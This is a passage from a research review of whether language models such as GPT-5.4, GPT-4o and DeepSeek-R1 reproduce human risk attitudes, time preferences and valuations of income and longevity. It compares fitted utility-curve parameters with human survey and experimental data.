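Three pairs of gambles are too few to support that conclusion. If probabilities are undistorted, anyone with an exponent between about 0.73 and 1.24 prefers the same option in every pair as someone who maximises expected value. In the fit, a change in the probability weights can also offset a change in the exponent. GPT-5.1 and Olmo 3 7B Think both followed expected value closely when the odds were stated, but their fitted exponents are 0.87 and 1.33, so their curves bend in opposite directions. The 95% interval for GPT-5.1, from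 1.28 to 1.35, doesn't contain the estimate of 0.87.

The human exponent is no better established, with an interval from 0.32 to 3.59. When Ge and colleagues fitted the more usual version of prospect theory, which has a separate parameter for loss aversion, the human exponent fell from 0.87 to 0.04 and the fit was about equally good. The same human choices therefore give a ρ of either 0.13, where the value curve is nearly straight, or 0.96, where it is nearly logarithmic. Ge and colleagues warn against treating the parameters as precise.

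Human and model decisiveness are also hard to compare because each human choice share combines many people's answers, while a model's share comes from repeated answers by the same model. A 50–50 split among people could mean that everyone was unsure, or that half firmly preferred one option and half the other. To distinguish these cases, the researchers would have to ask each person the same question several times.

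### Other estimates

Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, fitted ρ to lottery choices by 1,307 people in four cities. They then gave GPT-4o and o1-mini each person's age, gender, education, income and city, and asked the models to choose as that person. They asked three times and kept the majority answer. The Nanjing survey used the same payoff numbers as Holt and Laury's list. In Sydney and Hong Kong, people chose between a gamble and a sure amount, and in Dhaka they chose between two gambles.

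GPT-4o was more cautious than people in all four cities. The gap was large in Sydney. For a gamble there with an even chance of 0.5 or 20, people's average ρ implies a certainty equivalent of about 7.3, compared with about 5.6 for o1-mini and 1.7 for GPT-4o. In Hong Kong, o1-mini was less cautious than people, although Song and colleagues describe it as more cautious. The estimates for people varied in shape from city to city, while those for the models looked similar everywhere. The prompts told the models to focus on differences in expected value, which should have made them less cautious, so GPT-4o might be even more cautious without that instruction.

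In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 120 students in Xi'an and five models play a betting game. A coin was hidden in one of ten boxes of two types, and players bet 5% to 95% of their points on which type held it. A correct guess won as much as a wrong one lost, so a player maximising expected points should always bet 95% on the more common type. A player with a logarithmic value curve for points should bet 25% when the boxes are split six to four and 75% when they are split nine to one. The students bet about 25% when the odds were weak and raised their bets considerably as the odds improved, much as the logarithmic player would. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini bet around 90% whatever the odds, while GPT-4o usually bet below 50% and also changed its bets little as the odds changed.

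The risk aversion parameter for this game has its own scale, and the fit estimates probability distortion separately. The models' median distortion was between 4.8 and 5.0 on a scale that ends at 5, compared with a human median of 3.1. Because the models' distortion estimates are so close to the limit, the risk aversion parameter may also reflect behaviour unrelated to curvature.

*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted prospect theory to a Qwen model and compared the fitted parameters with the standard human values. The model's α was 1.06, which makes its curve for gains almost straight, and its loss aversion parameter, λ, was 1.54. The model barely distorted the probabilities of gains but did distort those of losses.

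The table gives all the curvature estimates as ρ, except for the betting game.

| Study and gambles | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, Sydney | 0.42 | GPT-4o 1.39, o1-mini 0.64 |
| Hong Kong | 0.77 | GPT-4o 1.62, o1-mini 0.51 |
| Dhaka | 0.31 | GPT-4o 0.83, o1-mini 0.80 |
| Nanjing | 0.13 | GPT-4o 0.36, o1-mini 0.23 |
| Ge and colleagues, stated odds | 0.13 | DeepSeek-R1 0.14, GPT-5.1 0.13, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.19, Claude Haiku 4.5 0.11, GPT-4.1 0.21 |
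| Histories of payoffs | 0.02 | DeepSeek-R1 0.01, GPT-5.1 −0.01, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.02, Claude Haiku 4.5 −0.07, GPT-4.1 −0.53 |
| *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, gains | 0.12 (1992 estimate) | Qwen −0.06 |
| Li and colleagues, betting game (own scale, medians) | 6.4 | GPT-4o 513, Gemini 1.5 Pro 693, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.36, o4-mini 0.009, DeepSeek-R1 0.002 |

Even for GPT-4o, the ratio of the model's ρ to the human ρ ranges from about 2 in Hong Kong to more than 3 in Sydney. Other models err in the opposite direction. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) found that a Llama and an OLMo model took more risks than standard models of human choice predict. No single correction would therefore turn a language model's ρ into a human one.

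### Preference or arithmetic

A ρ near zero may only mean that the model calculated the expected values and picked the option with the larger one. The choices in Marks and Vollberg's experiment look much like this. They had nine post-trained models choose between a sure amount and a gamble with outcomes of up to £12. GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value, and at most 10% when it had the lower. When the expected values were equal, most models preferred the sure amount. A slightly concave value curve would explain this, but so would a rule of picking the higher expected value and taking the sure amount in a tie.

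Prospect theory fitted the choices of eight of the nine models best, but their loss aversion was weak, with λ between 0.88 and 1.59, compared with about 2 in people. The ninth model, Llama 4 Maverick, rarely gambled whether or not the odds favoured it, and no formula fitted its choices well. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that Gemma 2 9B's choices among three-outcome gambles followed neither expected utility nor prospect theory. Fitting software will still return a value of ρ for such models, but that value doesn't describe anything stable.

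A researcher could separate preference from arithmetic by leaving expected values out of the prompt and using gambles whose expected values differ from the sure amount by known margins. A model that follows a curve should give up more expected value as the payoffs spread further apart, while one that avoids risk only in ties should switch at about the same margin whatever the spread. Using even chances throughout would keep the probability weight constant, so any change with the spread would come from the payoffs.

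### Whether any model matches people under two presentations

DeepSeek-R1's estimates of ρ are the closest to the human ones. Its ρ was 0.14, compared with 0.13 for people, when the question stated the odds, and 0.01, compared with 0.02, when the question showed past payoffs. But the human estimate for stated odds is too uncertain for the first match to mean much, and DeepSeek-R1 chose mostly by expected value while people did not. If ρ is the same despite this difference, it isn't measuring what distinguishes models from people.

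When people saw histories instead of stated gambles, their choices moved closer to expected value, while those of all seven commercial models moved further from it, most of all in the conversational models. The histories weren't always equivalent to the stated gambles, since 20 draws from a 10% chance contain no wins about 12% of the time. But people and models saw the same kind of histories, so this alone is unlikely to explain the opposite shifts.

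Changing the language of the question can matter as much. When Song and colleagues gave GPT-4o the Nanjing lotteries in Chinese instead of English, its ρ rose from 0.36 to 0.95. This moved it further from the real respondents, who had a ρ of 0.13 and had mostly answered in Chinese. For o1-mini, the same switch hardly changed ρ in Nanjing (0.23 in English, 0.25 in Chinese), but in Hong Kong it lowered ρ from 0.51 to 0.39, further from the human figure of 0.77.

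Marks and Vollberg asked models to rate how happy or unhappy a gambling win or loss would make them, on a scale from −50 to 50. When each outcome appeared in its own prompt, the fitted exponents were between 0.01 and 0.37, so small wins received high ratings and larger ones added little. When GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 rated all the outcomes in one prompt, their exponents rose from about 0.16 to 0.20 to between 0.87 and 0.98. Part of this rise could come from the list format, but the exponents also rose, to between 0.34 and 0.56, when the models rated outcomes one at a time with their earlier ratings in view. The one-prompt range includes the human exponent of 0.88, but the human figure comes from choices rather than ratings.

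On this evidence, no model reliably reproduces the human parameter for more than one presentation of the same gambles. A proper test would use several formats that should yield the same estimate. *Price risk aversion vs payoff risk aversion* (2025) uses data from a human experiment of this kind. The experiment's designers calibrated three sets of lotteries, including one based on Holt and Laury's, to be equivalent under expected utility. People's ρ may also vary across the three sets, so a good simulated respondent would have to reproduce any differences between formats as well as the average.

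## Tests against human respondents

Researchers have also compared simulated respondents with people on choices about length of life, working conditions and waiting for money. Some early studies took their human data from older experiments instead of asking people the same questions.

### Sooner and later money

In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023; published in a journal as *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Preferences?*), Goli and Singh offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a choice between 1,000 units of an imaginary currency in one month and a larger sum 1 to 36 months after that. The larger sum grew at an annual interest rate of 5% to 200%, so at the longest delay it ranged from 1,157 to 27,000 units. They asked in 22 languages and listed each option first in half of the prompts.

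GPT-3.5 chose to wait 22% of the time and GPT-4 only 16%. When Goli and Singh asked GPT-4 to explain its thinking before choosing, the figure rose to 34.5%.

GPT-3.5 was about as willing to wait at 5% interest as at 200%. It did respond to the amounts when both payments came at the same time, so it could tell which was larger, but a difference in timing overrode everything else. No value curve can describe a chooser like that. GPT-4 did respond to the interest rate, so Goli and Singh estimated a discount rate, δ, for it by valuing a payment of r due in d months at

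r / (1 + δ)^(d/12)

When asked in English about dollar amounts, GPT-4 discounted the future at about 119% a year, compared with 4% to 30% in older human studies that also used dollars. At 119%, $100 due in a year is worth $46 today, and at 30% it is worth $77. Across the 22 languages, having the model write out its reasoning lowered δ from around 2 to around 1.3, which is closer to the human studies that Goli and Singh cite but still above them, since all of those have a δ below 1.

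Curvature in the value of money could account for some of this impatience, because the formula treats 2,000 units as worth exactly twice 1,000. If value instead followed a power curve with ρ = 0.5, the same dollar choices would imply a discount rate of 48%. The same correction would also lower the human estimates, so curvature does not necessarily explain the gap between GPT-4 and people.

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had GPT divide budgets in choices about risk, time, other people and food. GPT's decisions were closer than people's to maximising a utility function, so testing the model only for consistency would have missed the problem.

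### The life-story experiment

Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, gave people and GPT-5.4 identical choices. Each question presented two completed life stories, several paragraphs long, and asked "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" One sample story follows a folk musician from Knoxville who tours with her brothers, collects cowboy boots and dies of meningitis. There were 28 basic stories, and the researchers randomised five details:

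- the age at death, from 60 to 90
- the household income, from two-thirds to four-thirds of a typical figure for the person's occupation
- the year of death, from 2000 to 2019, which together with the age at death fixes the year of birth
- whether one of the two stories mentioned hardship at work
- whether one of them mentioned good health before the final illness

The human data come from 2,907 Americans, who made 29,748 choices in an online survey in spring 2025. Abdel Haq and colleagues dropped anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a choice, and weighted the rest to match US adults on age, gender, race, education and income. Many respondents returned about four weeks later for a second survey, which repeated one of their earlier questions.

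GPT-5.4 received the same pairs, with an instruction to answer as an adult American. It answered each pair twice, once directly and once with reasoning. The human results were still unpublished, so they couldn't have been in the model's training data. That data could have included earlier research on related questions, such as how much extra pay people receive for dangerous jobs.

### How well the model predicts a choice

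| | People | GPT-5.4, direct | GPT-5.4, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with a random person's choice on the same pair | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Correlation with own answer when asked again | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Estimated share of answers given at random | 30% | 9% | 6% |
| Estimated rate of inferring the majority's preference | – | 86% | 92% |

People chose each story about half the time, so a correlation of 0.22 means that two people agreed on 61% of pairs. GPT-5.4 predicted a random person's choice better than another person's choice did, agreeing on 66% of pairs when it answered directly and 68% when it reasoned first.

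Another person is a poor guide partly because people answer carelessly and partly because they want different things. Abdel Haq and colleagues separate the two in three steps:

1. Suppose a person picks at random with probability ν and otherwise follows her real preference. Her answers to the same question on two occasions then have a correlation of (1 − ν)². The observed correlation is 0.49, so 1 − ν is 0.70 and ν is 0.30.
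2. If everyone had the same real preferences, two different people would also have a correlation of 0.49. The actual figure is 0.22, so their preferences must differ. Abdel Haq and colleagues assume that the share preferring a given story varies between pairs according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. On this assumption, an average of 80% of people really prefer one story and 20% the other.
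3. A model that always sided with the majority would still disagree with the minority and with the random answers. For direct answers, the highest correlation it could reach is 0.70 × 0.91 × 0.59 = 0.38. The first two factors allow for noise in the human and model answers, and the third is the average gap between the majority's share and the minority's. The observed 0.33 is 86% of this maximum. For reasoned answers the maximum is 0.39, and the observed 0.36 is 92% of it.

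The 86% and 92% slightly understate how often GPT-5.4 sides with the majority, because the calculation assumes that when a model fails to infer the majority's preference, it guesses and is right half the time. Apart from its random answers, GPT-5.4 would therefore share the majority's preference on about 93% of pairs with direct answers and 96% with reasoned ones. However, the standard errors on the 86% and 92% are about 12 percentage points, so the data are compatible with perfect inference and with inference considerably worse than estimated.

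The calculation also assumes that people answer at random equally often on every pair. They probably do so more often when the two lives are about equally attractive, as a random utility model predicts. If so, the split between noise and disagreement would change.

One other person's answer is also an easy benchmark to beat. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), which covers survey questions on subjects such as cultural values, instead compares models with a simple statistical prediction based on how real people with the same demographics answered. In the life-story experiment, the obvious benchmark is a regression fitted to the human choices. The one that Abdel Haq and colleagues report explains 20% of the variation in those choices. If its predictions were converted to a single choice per pair, their correlation with a person's choices would be roughly 0.36 (assuming the original predictions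 follow a bell curve). GPT-5.4 with reasoning does about as well without having seen any of the nearly 30,000 human answers used to fit the regression.

### What a longer life is worth

A model can predict most choices and still get the value of a longer life wrong. To measure such values, Abdel Haq and colleagues regress the choices on the differences between the two stories in log income, log age at death and the other randomised details. They also include a constant for each of the 28 stories, so that fixed details such as the cowboy boots and the meningitis don't affect the estimates. The table gives each coefficient as a multiple of the human one.

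| Detail | People | GPT-5.4, direct | GPT-5.4, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log income | 1 | 1.27 | 0.89 |
| Log age at death | 1 | 1.84 | 2.02 |
| Hardship at work | 1 | 0.87 | 1.56 |
| Story shown first | 1 | −5.15 | 1.68 |

The model's coefficient on an attribute can be larger than the human one even when its valuation of that attribute is no higher. If a fifth of human respondents chose at random, for example, every human coefficient would shrink by a fifth. Dividing each coefficient by the income coefficient cancels this shrinkage and gives a valuation.

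GPT-5.4's direct answers overvalue longevity by about 45% relative to human respondents (1.84 / 1.27 = 1.45), and its reasoned answers overvalue it by about 127% (2.02 / 0.89 = 2.27). If people would give up 10% of their income for a given increase in lifespan, the corresponding figure would be about 14% in the model's direct answers and 21% in its reasoned answers. By the same calculation, the direct answers undervalue avoiding hardship by about 31%, and the reasoned answers overvalue it by about 75%.

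Abdel Haq and colleagues point out that both direct valuations are statistically compatible with the human ones. The 95% confidence intervals for the errors only just include zero, running from about −2% to +91% for longevity and from about −66% to +3% for hardship. These intervals are too wide to show that the model is accurate. The reasoned longevity valuation is clearly too high, with an error interval from about +39% to +214%.

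The model did better on whole stories. Dividing each story's constant by the income coefficient gives the value, in income, of its combination of family, career, hobbies and manner of death. The model's direct valuations explain 84% of the variation in the human ones, with a slope of 1.00, so when people valued one story more than another, the model's valuation was higher by about the same amount. With reasoning, the slope is 1.28 and the share explained falls to 58%. Neither slope differs reliably from 1.

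### Why reasoning improved predictions but not valuations

Reasoning raised the weight on longevity by about 10% but cut the weight on income by 30%, so most of the extra error in the longevity valuation comes from underweighting income.

A model that underrates income will still often pick the life that more respondents chose, because income at most doubled within a given story, so other things probably decided many of the choices. But every valuation has the income coefficient as its denominator, so underrating income inflates the value of everything else.

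Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning draws the model's attention to the most striking features of a life. Income and longevity appear in every story and differ only in degree, so weighing them may depend more on feeling than on deliberation. The model's summaries of its reasoning offer some support for the claim about attention. For one sample pair, with incomes of $124,000 and $83,000, a summary mentions only "a good income" in one life and "less income" in the other, which is enough to choose between the lives but too vague to determine how much the difference in income should count.

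Order effects may also explain part of the improvement in prediction. When the model answered directly, its order effect was five times as strong as people's and went in the opposite direction. With reasoning, it was 1.7 times as strong and went in the same direction. The model saw the stories in the same order as the respondents, so removing a bias that pushed its answers away from theirs should increase agreement. The regression includes a term for order, which should keep most of the bias out of the valuations.

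GPT-5.4's order bias was hard to foresee because GPT-4o's was small. In a pretest with GPT-4o, Abdel Haq and colleagues compared four kinds of option label and found little average order bias with A and B, which was one reason they chose those letters. In the main experiment, GPT-4o's order effect was 0.63 times the human one.

Wang (2025), in *Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models*, also found that reasoning helped with prediction. In a survey about home heating, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 predicted 77% of people's choices, the highest average accuracy of the models tested. A researcher who chose a model on accuracy alone would favour reasoning in both studies, but in the life-story experiment reasoning gave the worse longevity valuation.

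### Results from other models

Abdel Haq and colleagues also tested six older or smaller OpenAI models. The valuation columns show how far each model is from people.

| Model | Correlation with a random person | Longevity valuation | Hardship valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, direct | 0.33 | +44% | −32% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoned | 0.36 | +126% | +75% |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | −5% | +20% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.26 | −72% | +34% |
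| GPT-4.1 | 0.33 | −31% | −31% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.27 | −51% | −45% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 0.36 | +42% | +76% |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 0.30 | +21% | +65% |

GPT-4o comes closest to the human valuation of longevity, although it is among the weaker predictors of choices and gave the least consistent answers. GPT-5.4 with reasoning predicts choices as well as any model but has the largest error on longevity. Without the human survey, a researcher looking only at the models' answers would have had no reason to trust GPT-4o on this question.

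The o3 results also suggest that reasoning doesn't always badly distort the longevity valuation. o3 predicts choices as well as GPT-5.4 does with reasoning, and its error on longevity is about a third as large. All three sets of reasoned answers overstate how bad hardship is by similar amounts, but this could be chance, because the standard errors exceed 40 percentage points and all three sets are compared with the same human benchmark.

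The direction of error also varies across other studies, so, as with risk aversion, no single correction would fit them all. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) reports that in a laptop study by Brand and colleagues, GPT-3.5's willingness to pay for storage and memory was 64% to 90% of people's.

### The experiment assumes the logarithm

The life-story valuations depend on a logarithmic curve for income, but the experiment doesn't test whether the curve is logarithmic. The regression uses log income and log age at death, and it isn't compared with a straight line or a power curve.

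The income range was also too narrow for such a test. Within a given story, income ran from two-thirds to four-thirds of the baseline, a single doubling. The logarithm rises by ln(2) = 0.69 over that range, and a straight line joining its two ends lies only about 0.06 below it at the midpoint. Incomes differed more between stories, but each story's constant absorbs that difference along with everything else about the story.

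The human income coefficient has a standard error of 14%, even though it uses all the variation in log income. The bend in the curve accounts for less than 1% of that variation. A rough calculation suggests that a straight line and a logarithm would differ by about two-thirds of a standard error, so the human data couldn't distinguish them.

The same problem applies to age at death. Between ages 60 and 90, the logarithm rises by 0.41 and departs from a straight line by about 0.02. Using the logarithm of the whole lifespan also makes an extra year at 60 worth one and a half times as much as an extra year at 90. Someone who thinks about the years she has left would have a different curve.

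In an earlier feasibility check, Abdel Haq and colleagues covered a wider range. For each of three pairs of stories, they fixed one life and varied the other over ten incomes, in steps of $10,000 or $20,000, and ten ages at death from 59 to 95. They asked GPT-4o about each of the 100 combinations 50 times and recorded the probability it gave to the variable life. The resulting maps show indifference regions, where the two lives are about equally attractive.

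The probabilities mostly rose with both income and longevity, as one would expect from a sensible chooser. The pattern was clear for one pair, moderately clear for another and noisy for the third. The check used GPT-4o rather than GPT-5.4, and there is no human map to compare the results with.

Researchers could use maps like these to measure curvature. Suppose someone on $50,000 would give up $10,000 a year to live to 79 instead of 75. If her value curve for income is logarithmic, she would give up a fifth of her income at any level, so on $150,000 she would give up $30,000. If the curve is a straight line, she would still give up $10,000. A human survey would need only a few combinations of income and lifespan, chosen where these predictions differ most.

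### Health states

Health economists have a standard way of asking such questions, called the time trade-off, in which a person imagines living for ten years with a health problem and says how many years in full health would be equally good. Researchers often describe the problem using EQ-5D, a questionnaire that covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. If a person judges ten years with severe back pain to be as good as 6.4 healthy years, the standard calculation gives that state a value of 0.64, where 1 is full health and 0 is death.

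That calculation assumes every healthy year is worth the same. If value instead grows with the square root of the number of years (a power curve with ρ = 0.5), the state is worth √0.64 = 0.8.

A second standard question can reveal the difference. In a standard gamble, the person chooses between ten years with the health problem and a treatment that gives her ten healthy years with probability p and kills her immediately otherwise. If she maximises expected utility, she is indifferent when p equals the value of the state. With a straight-line curve for years she would name 0.64 in this example, and with ρ = 0.5 she would name 0.8. The two answers together therefore give ρ:

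1 − ρ = ln(p) / ln(x / 10)

Here x is the number of healthy years from the time trade-off. The estimate has the same problems as any based on a gamble, but both questions are easy to ask a model, and human answers are available for comparison.

Many countries have published tables of values for EQ-5D health states, and a model could reproduce them from memory. A fair test would describe conditions in new words and use human answers that were not yet public when the model was trained, as in the life-story experiment.

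The life stories provide little evidence about the value of health. The sentence about good health had no clear effect on people's answers, and its coefficient was smaller than the standard error. The sentence affected GPT-5.4's direct answers 4.7 times as much as people's answers, and the model's reasoned answers 3.6 times as much, but these ratios are very imprecise because the human estimate is so uncertain.

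### Whether simulated people differ as real people do

The main life-story results describe one average American. To see whether GPT-5.4 could represent individuals, Abdel Haq and colleagues repeated the experiment with two prompts that were more detailed. The first gave the respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children. The second added their answers to eight questions about attitudes, such as how important it is to live a long life.

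| Answers and prompt | Correlation with the respondent | Longevity valuation | Hardship valuation | Slope of story valuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, adult American | 0.33 | +44% | −32% | 1.00 |
| Direct, demographics | 0.33 | +61% | −16% | 1.10 |
| Direct, demographics and attitudes | 0.36 | +35% | −25% | 0.84 |
| Reasoned, adult American | 0.36 | +126% | +75% | 1.28 |
| Reasoned, demographics | 0.36 | +95% | +44% | 1.44 |
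| Reasoned, demographics and attitudes | 0.33 | +64% | −53% | 0.41 |

The extra details gave no overall improvement. They halved the reasoned longevity error, but the slope of the story valuations always moved further from 1, falling to 0.41 in the last row. The model used the details, because its choices changed more than they would have if it had answered the original prompt again, but the changes didn't reliably bring it closer to the person it was meant to represent.

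This doesn't prove that the model misunderstands individuals, since the details may not help much in predicting which life someone would choose. A regression of people's own choices on their attitudes would show how much improvement was possible. The detailed prompts left out the respondent's income, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-5.4 answers questions about money differently when simulating rich and poor people.

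*Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* reports a much larger test, which covers differences between people around the world. It simulates the Global Preference Survey, which measured willingness to take risks, patience, altruism, trust and two kinds of reciprocity among 80,000 people in 76 countries (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2015, *The Nature and Predictive Power of Preferences*). Eight models each answered as about 70,000 of the original respondents, in 74 countries and 42 languages. The prompts gave each person's age, gender, region, country and self-rated cognitive ability, but again not income.

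The simulated answers were only modestly related to the real ones. For willingness to take risks, the models' predictions correlated positively with people's answers within nearly every country. But people whom the models rated one point higher scored only about 0.2 points higher in the human survey. Across all six preferences, this figure averaged 0.09, and it fell to 0.02 after controlling for age, gender and cognitive ability. The predictions mostly reflected which groups take more risks or give more to charity, so a table of group averages would have supplied much of the same information.

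The models matched human answers less well for countries than for individuals. Averaging over many people usually improves predictions because individual errors cancel out, so this suggests that the models made similar errors for everyone in a country. In the human survey, patience and national income per head have a correlation of 0.63, while across the eight models the correlation ranges from −0.29 to 0.29. The best model, GPT-4o, reproduced 13 of 35 published findings about countries and 12 of 18 about individuals. GPT-4o mini reproduced 1 of the 35 and 14 of the 18.

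The models also exaggerated some differences between groups. All eight overstated how much more altruistic women are than men. Risk-taking rose more steeply with self-rated maths ability in the simulated data (a coefficient of 0.18 to 0.24) than in the human data (0.05). A real person's willingness to take risks depends on many things, including upbringing and savings, but a simulated person consists of a few traits in a prompt, so those traits largely determine its answers.

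Simulated people within a group, by contrast, can be almost identical. DeepSeek V3 gave every simulated respondent in Botswana the same altruism score. The problem is milder in the life-story experiment, where the regression explains 52% of the variation in GPT-5.4's direct choices and 59% in its reasoned ones, but only 20% in people's. The extra variation in people's choices is partly noise, which a researcher may want to remove, and partly real disagreement, since about a fifth of people prefer the life that the majority rejects on a typical pair.

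Losing that disagreement can distort even an average value curve. Suppose half of a population has a ρ of 0.5 and the other half a ρ of 2. If an extra dollar at an income of $100,000 is worth one unit to everyone, an extra dollar at $10,000 is worth 3.2 units to the first half and 100 to the second, or about 52 on average. In a simulated population where everyone has the average ρ of 1.25, it would be worth about 18.

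## Telling human biases from artifacts of training

A simulated value curve can match the human one even if the model reaches its answers in a way that no person would. The difference doesn't show as long as the questions stay the same, but it matters when a researcher asks the model a question that nobody has asked people, which is usually the point of simulating respondents.

### Three routes to the same answer

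For someone with a logarithmic value curve, a coin toss that fixes income for life at $80,000 or $20,000 is exactly as good as a guaranteed $40,000. A model might also answer $40,000, for at least three reasons. It may be reproducing an answer from its training data, since textbooks and papers describe many such gambles along with people's typical responses. It may have learned a cautious rule, such as taking a fifth off the average of any gamble, because its developers rewarded careful advice. Or its answer may reflect a value curve like people's, in which an extra dollar counts for more when income is low.

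If we lower the worse income to $5,000, the three routes no longer agree.

| Route | Answer for $80,000 or $20,000 | Answer for $80,000 or $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a published answer | $40,000 | $40,000 again, or $42,500 if the model falls back on the average |
| Taking a fifth off the average | $40,000 | $34,000 |
| Weighing incomes on a logarithmic curve | $40,000 | $20,000 |

Other changes also separate the routes. Recall should fail on questions whose answers nobody has published. Caution that comes from post-training should be missing from the base model. A model that weighs outcomes as people do should share their biases, and those biases should grow and shrink under the same conditions. Real models probably mix all three routes, so a test is more likely to show which one dominates than to rule the others out.

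### Comparing models before and after post-training

*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) compared base and post-trained versions of two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. It also tested a Qwen model specialised in mathematics and a Llama model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The models chose between two lotteries at a time, with average payoffs of $100 to $1,000. The lotteries were randomly generated, so no model could have memorised the answers.

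Wang and colleagues compared ten kinds of curve, including a straight line, a quadratic, the power family, prospect theory's curve, and a curve that bends one way for middling sums and the other way for small and large ones. They also included Epstein–Zin utility, which economists designed to separate a person's attitude to risk from their attitude to waiting. They judged each curve by how many choices it predicted correctly on questions not used to fit it, where guessing would get about half right.

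| Model | Best-fitting curve | Choices predicted | Estimated ρ (94% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | Epstein–Zin | 70% | 0.91 (0.00 to 1.94) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | Epstein–Zin | 94% | 3.53 (3.42 to 3.64) |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | Power family | 75% | 0.66 (0.28 to 1.19) |
| Qwen2.5 7B, post-trained | Power family | 83% | 0.56 (0.46 to 0.62) |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | Epstein–Zin | 74% | 0.92 (0.00 to 1.84) |
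| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | Expo-power (a more flexible family) | 60% | not comparable |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models trained to follow instructions behave much like the decision-makers in standard economic theory, while base models do not. The Llama results support this. The fitting method starts from an assumed range for ρ and updates it with the data. For the base model, the average moved from 0.80 to 0.91 and the spread barely changed, so the model's choices provided little information about its curvature. The post-trained model's curve is precisely estimated and shows strong risk aversion. With a ρ of 3.5, an even chance of $100 or $200 is worth the same as a guaranteed $123, compared with $141 on a logarithmic curve.

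The choice of Epstein–Zin over the power family for Llama probably means less than it seems to. For a single lottery, the two formulas should rank any two options the same way if ρ is the same, yet the power family predicted only 56% of the post-trained model's choices. The gap between the two must therefore come from how each formula turns differences in value into choice probabilities, or from a fit that failed to find the best ρ.

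The Qwen comparison is less reliable. For six of the seven curves with published accuracies, the base and post-trained models have the same accuracy to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. The fits also assumed that ρ is positive, so the power family could not have represented risk-seeking. The base and post-trained models also received different prompts, which could explain part of the difference between them.

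A standard questionnaire on financial risk, on which higher scores mean more risk-taking, gives some further evidence of learned caution. With neutral instructions, post-training lowered Llama's score from 27.8 to 25.6 and Qwen's from 26.9 to 22.7. Post-training also made the models much easier to steer. Base Llama scored 21 when told to be cautious and 31 when told to be aggressive, while post-trained Llama scored 15 and 42. Wang and colleagues, like Buchanan and Foster, could train the models to adopt risk attitudes chosen in advance.

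Wang and colleagues had no human answers to compare with. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models by how well their choice probabilities correlated with real people's choices. In games with several rounds, such as bargaining and repeated versions of the prisoner's dilemma, the base model did better in 213 of 235 comparisons. The base model still did better about five times as often as the post-trained one when both received the same prompt format, so the difference comes from the training.

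For lotteries the result was reversed. Shapira and colleagues used 1,001 choices between two gambles, each answered by about 30 people. The post-trained model predicted people's choices better in roughly 62 of 90 model pairs. Post-trained models also did better on single-round games, where their predictions were closer to the textbook solution. Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training teaches models what people approve of, which resembles what people do only when the problem is simple. A good match on simple lotteries may therefore show that both the model and the people are close to the textbook answer. The correlation also ignores the overall level of caution, so a model much more cautious than people could still score well.

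A bias that appears only after post-training may still come from pretraining. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested this by finetuning two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own instruction data and on each other's, three times with each dataset. They then tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases. The models' patterns of bias depended more on the base model than on the instruction data. The same was true of versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

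This was true even though some of the biases barely existed in the base models. The certainty effect, an excessive preference for sure outcomes, was 0.00 in base OLMo and 0.09 in base T5 on a scale from −1 to 1. After each model's original post-training, it was −0.13 in OLMo and 0.17 in T5. Itzhak and colleagues infer that the first stage of training leaves tendencies that show up only later. If so, the absence of caution in a base model is weaker evidence against a human source than it appears, because the base model may be bad at expressing its tendencies in a questionnaire.

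### Changing a famous problem

The St. Petersburg game is a good test because it is famous and Daniel Bernoulli proposed the logarithmic curve as an answer to it. Someone flips a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible ending adds $1 to the average payoff (a half of $2, a quarter of $4, an eighth of $8), and there are infinitely many possible endings, so the average is infinite. Yet people will pay very little to play. In a version with prizes half as large, they rarely offer more than $10, according to Peters (2011), *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*.

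If value is logarithmic in total wealth, the game is worth about $8 to someone with $100 and about $14 to someone with $10,000. The huge prizes add little because their odds shrink much faster than their value grows.

In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, mostly with their reasoning mode switched off. Twenty-six of the models named a finite sum at a temperature of 0.7, and the median was $10. On this question alone, most of them look like cautious people.

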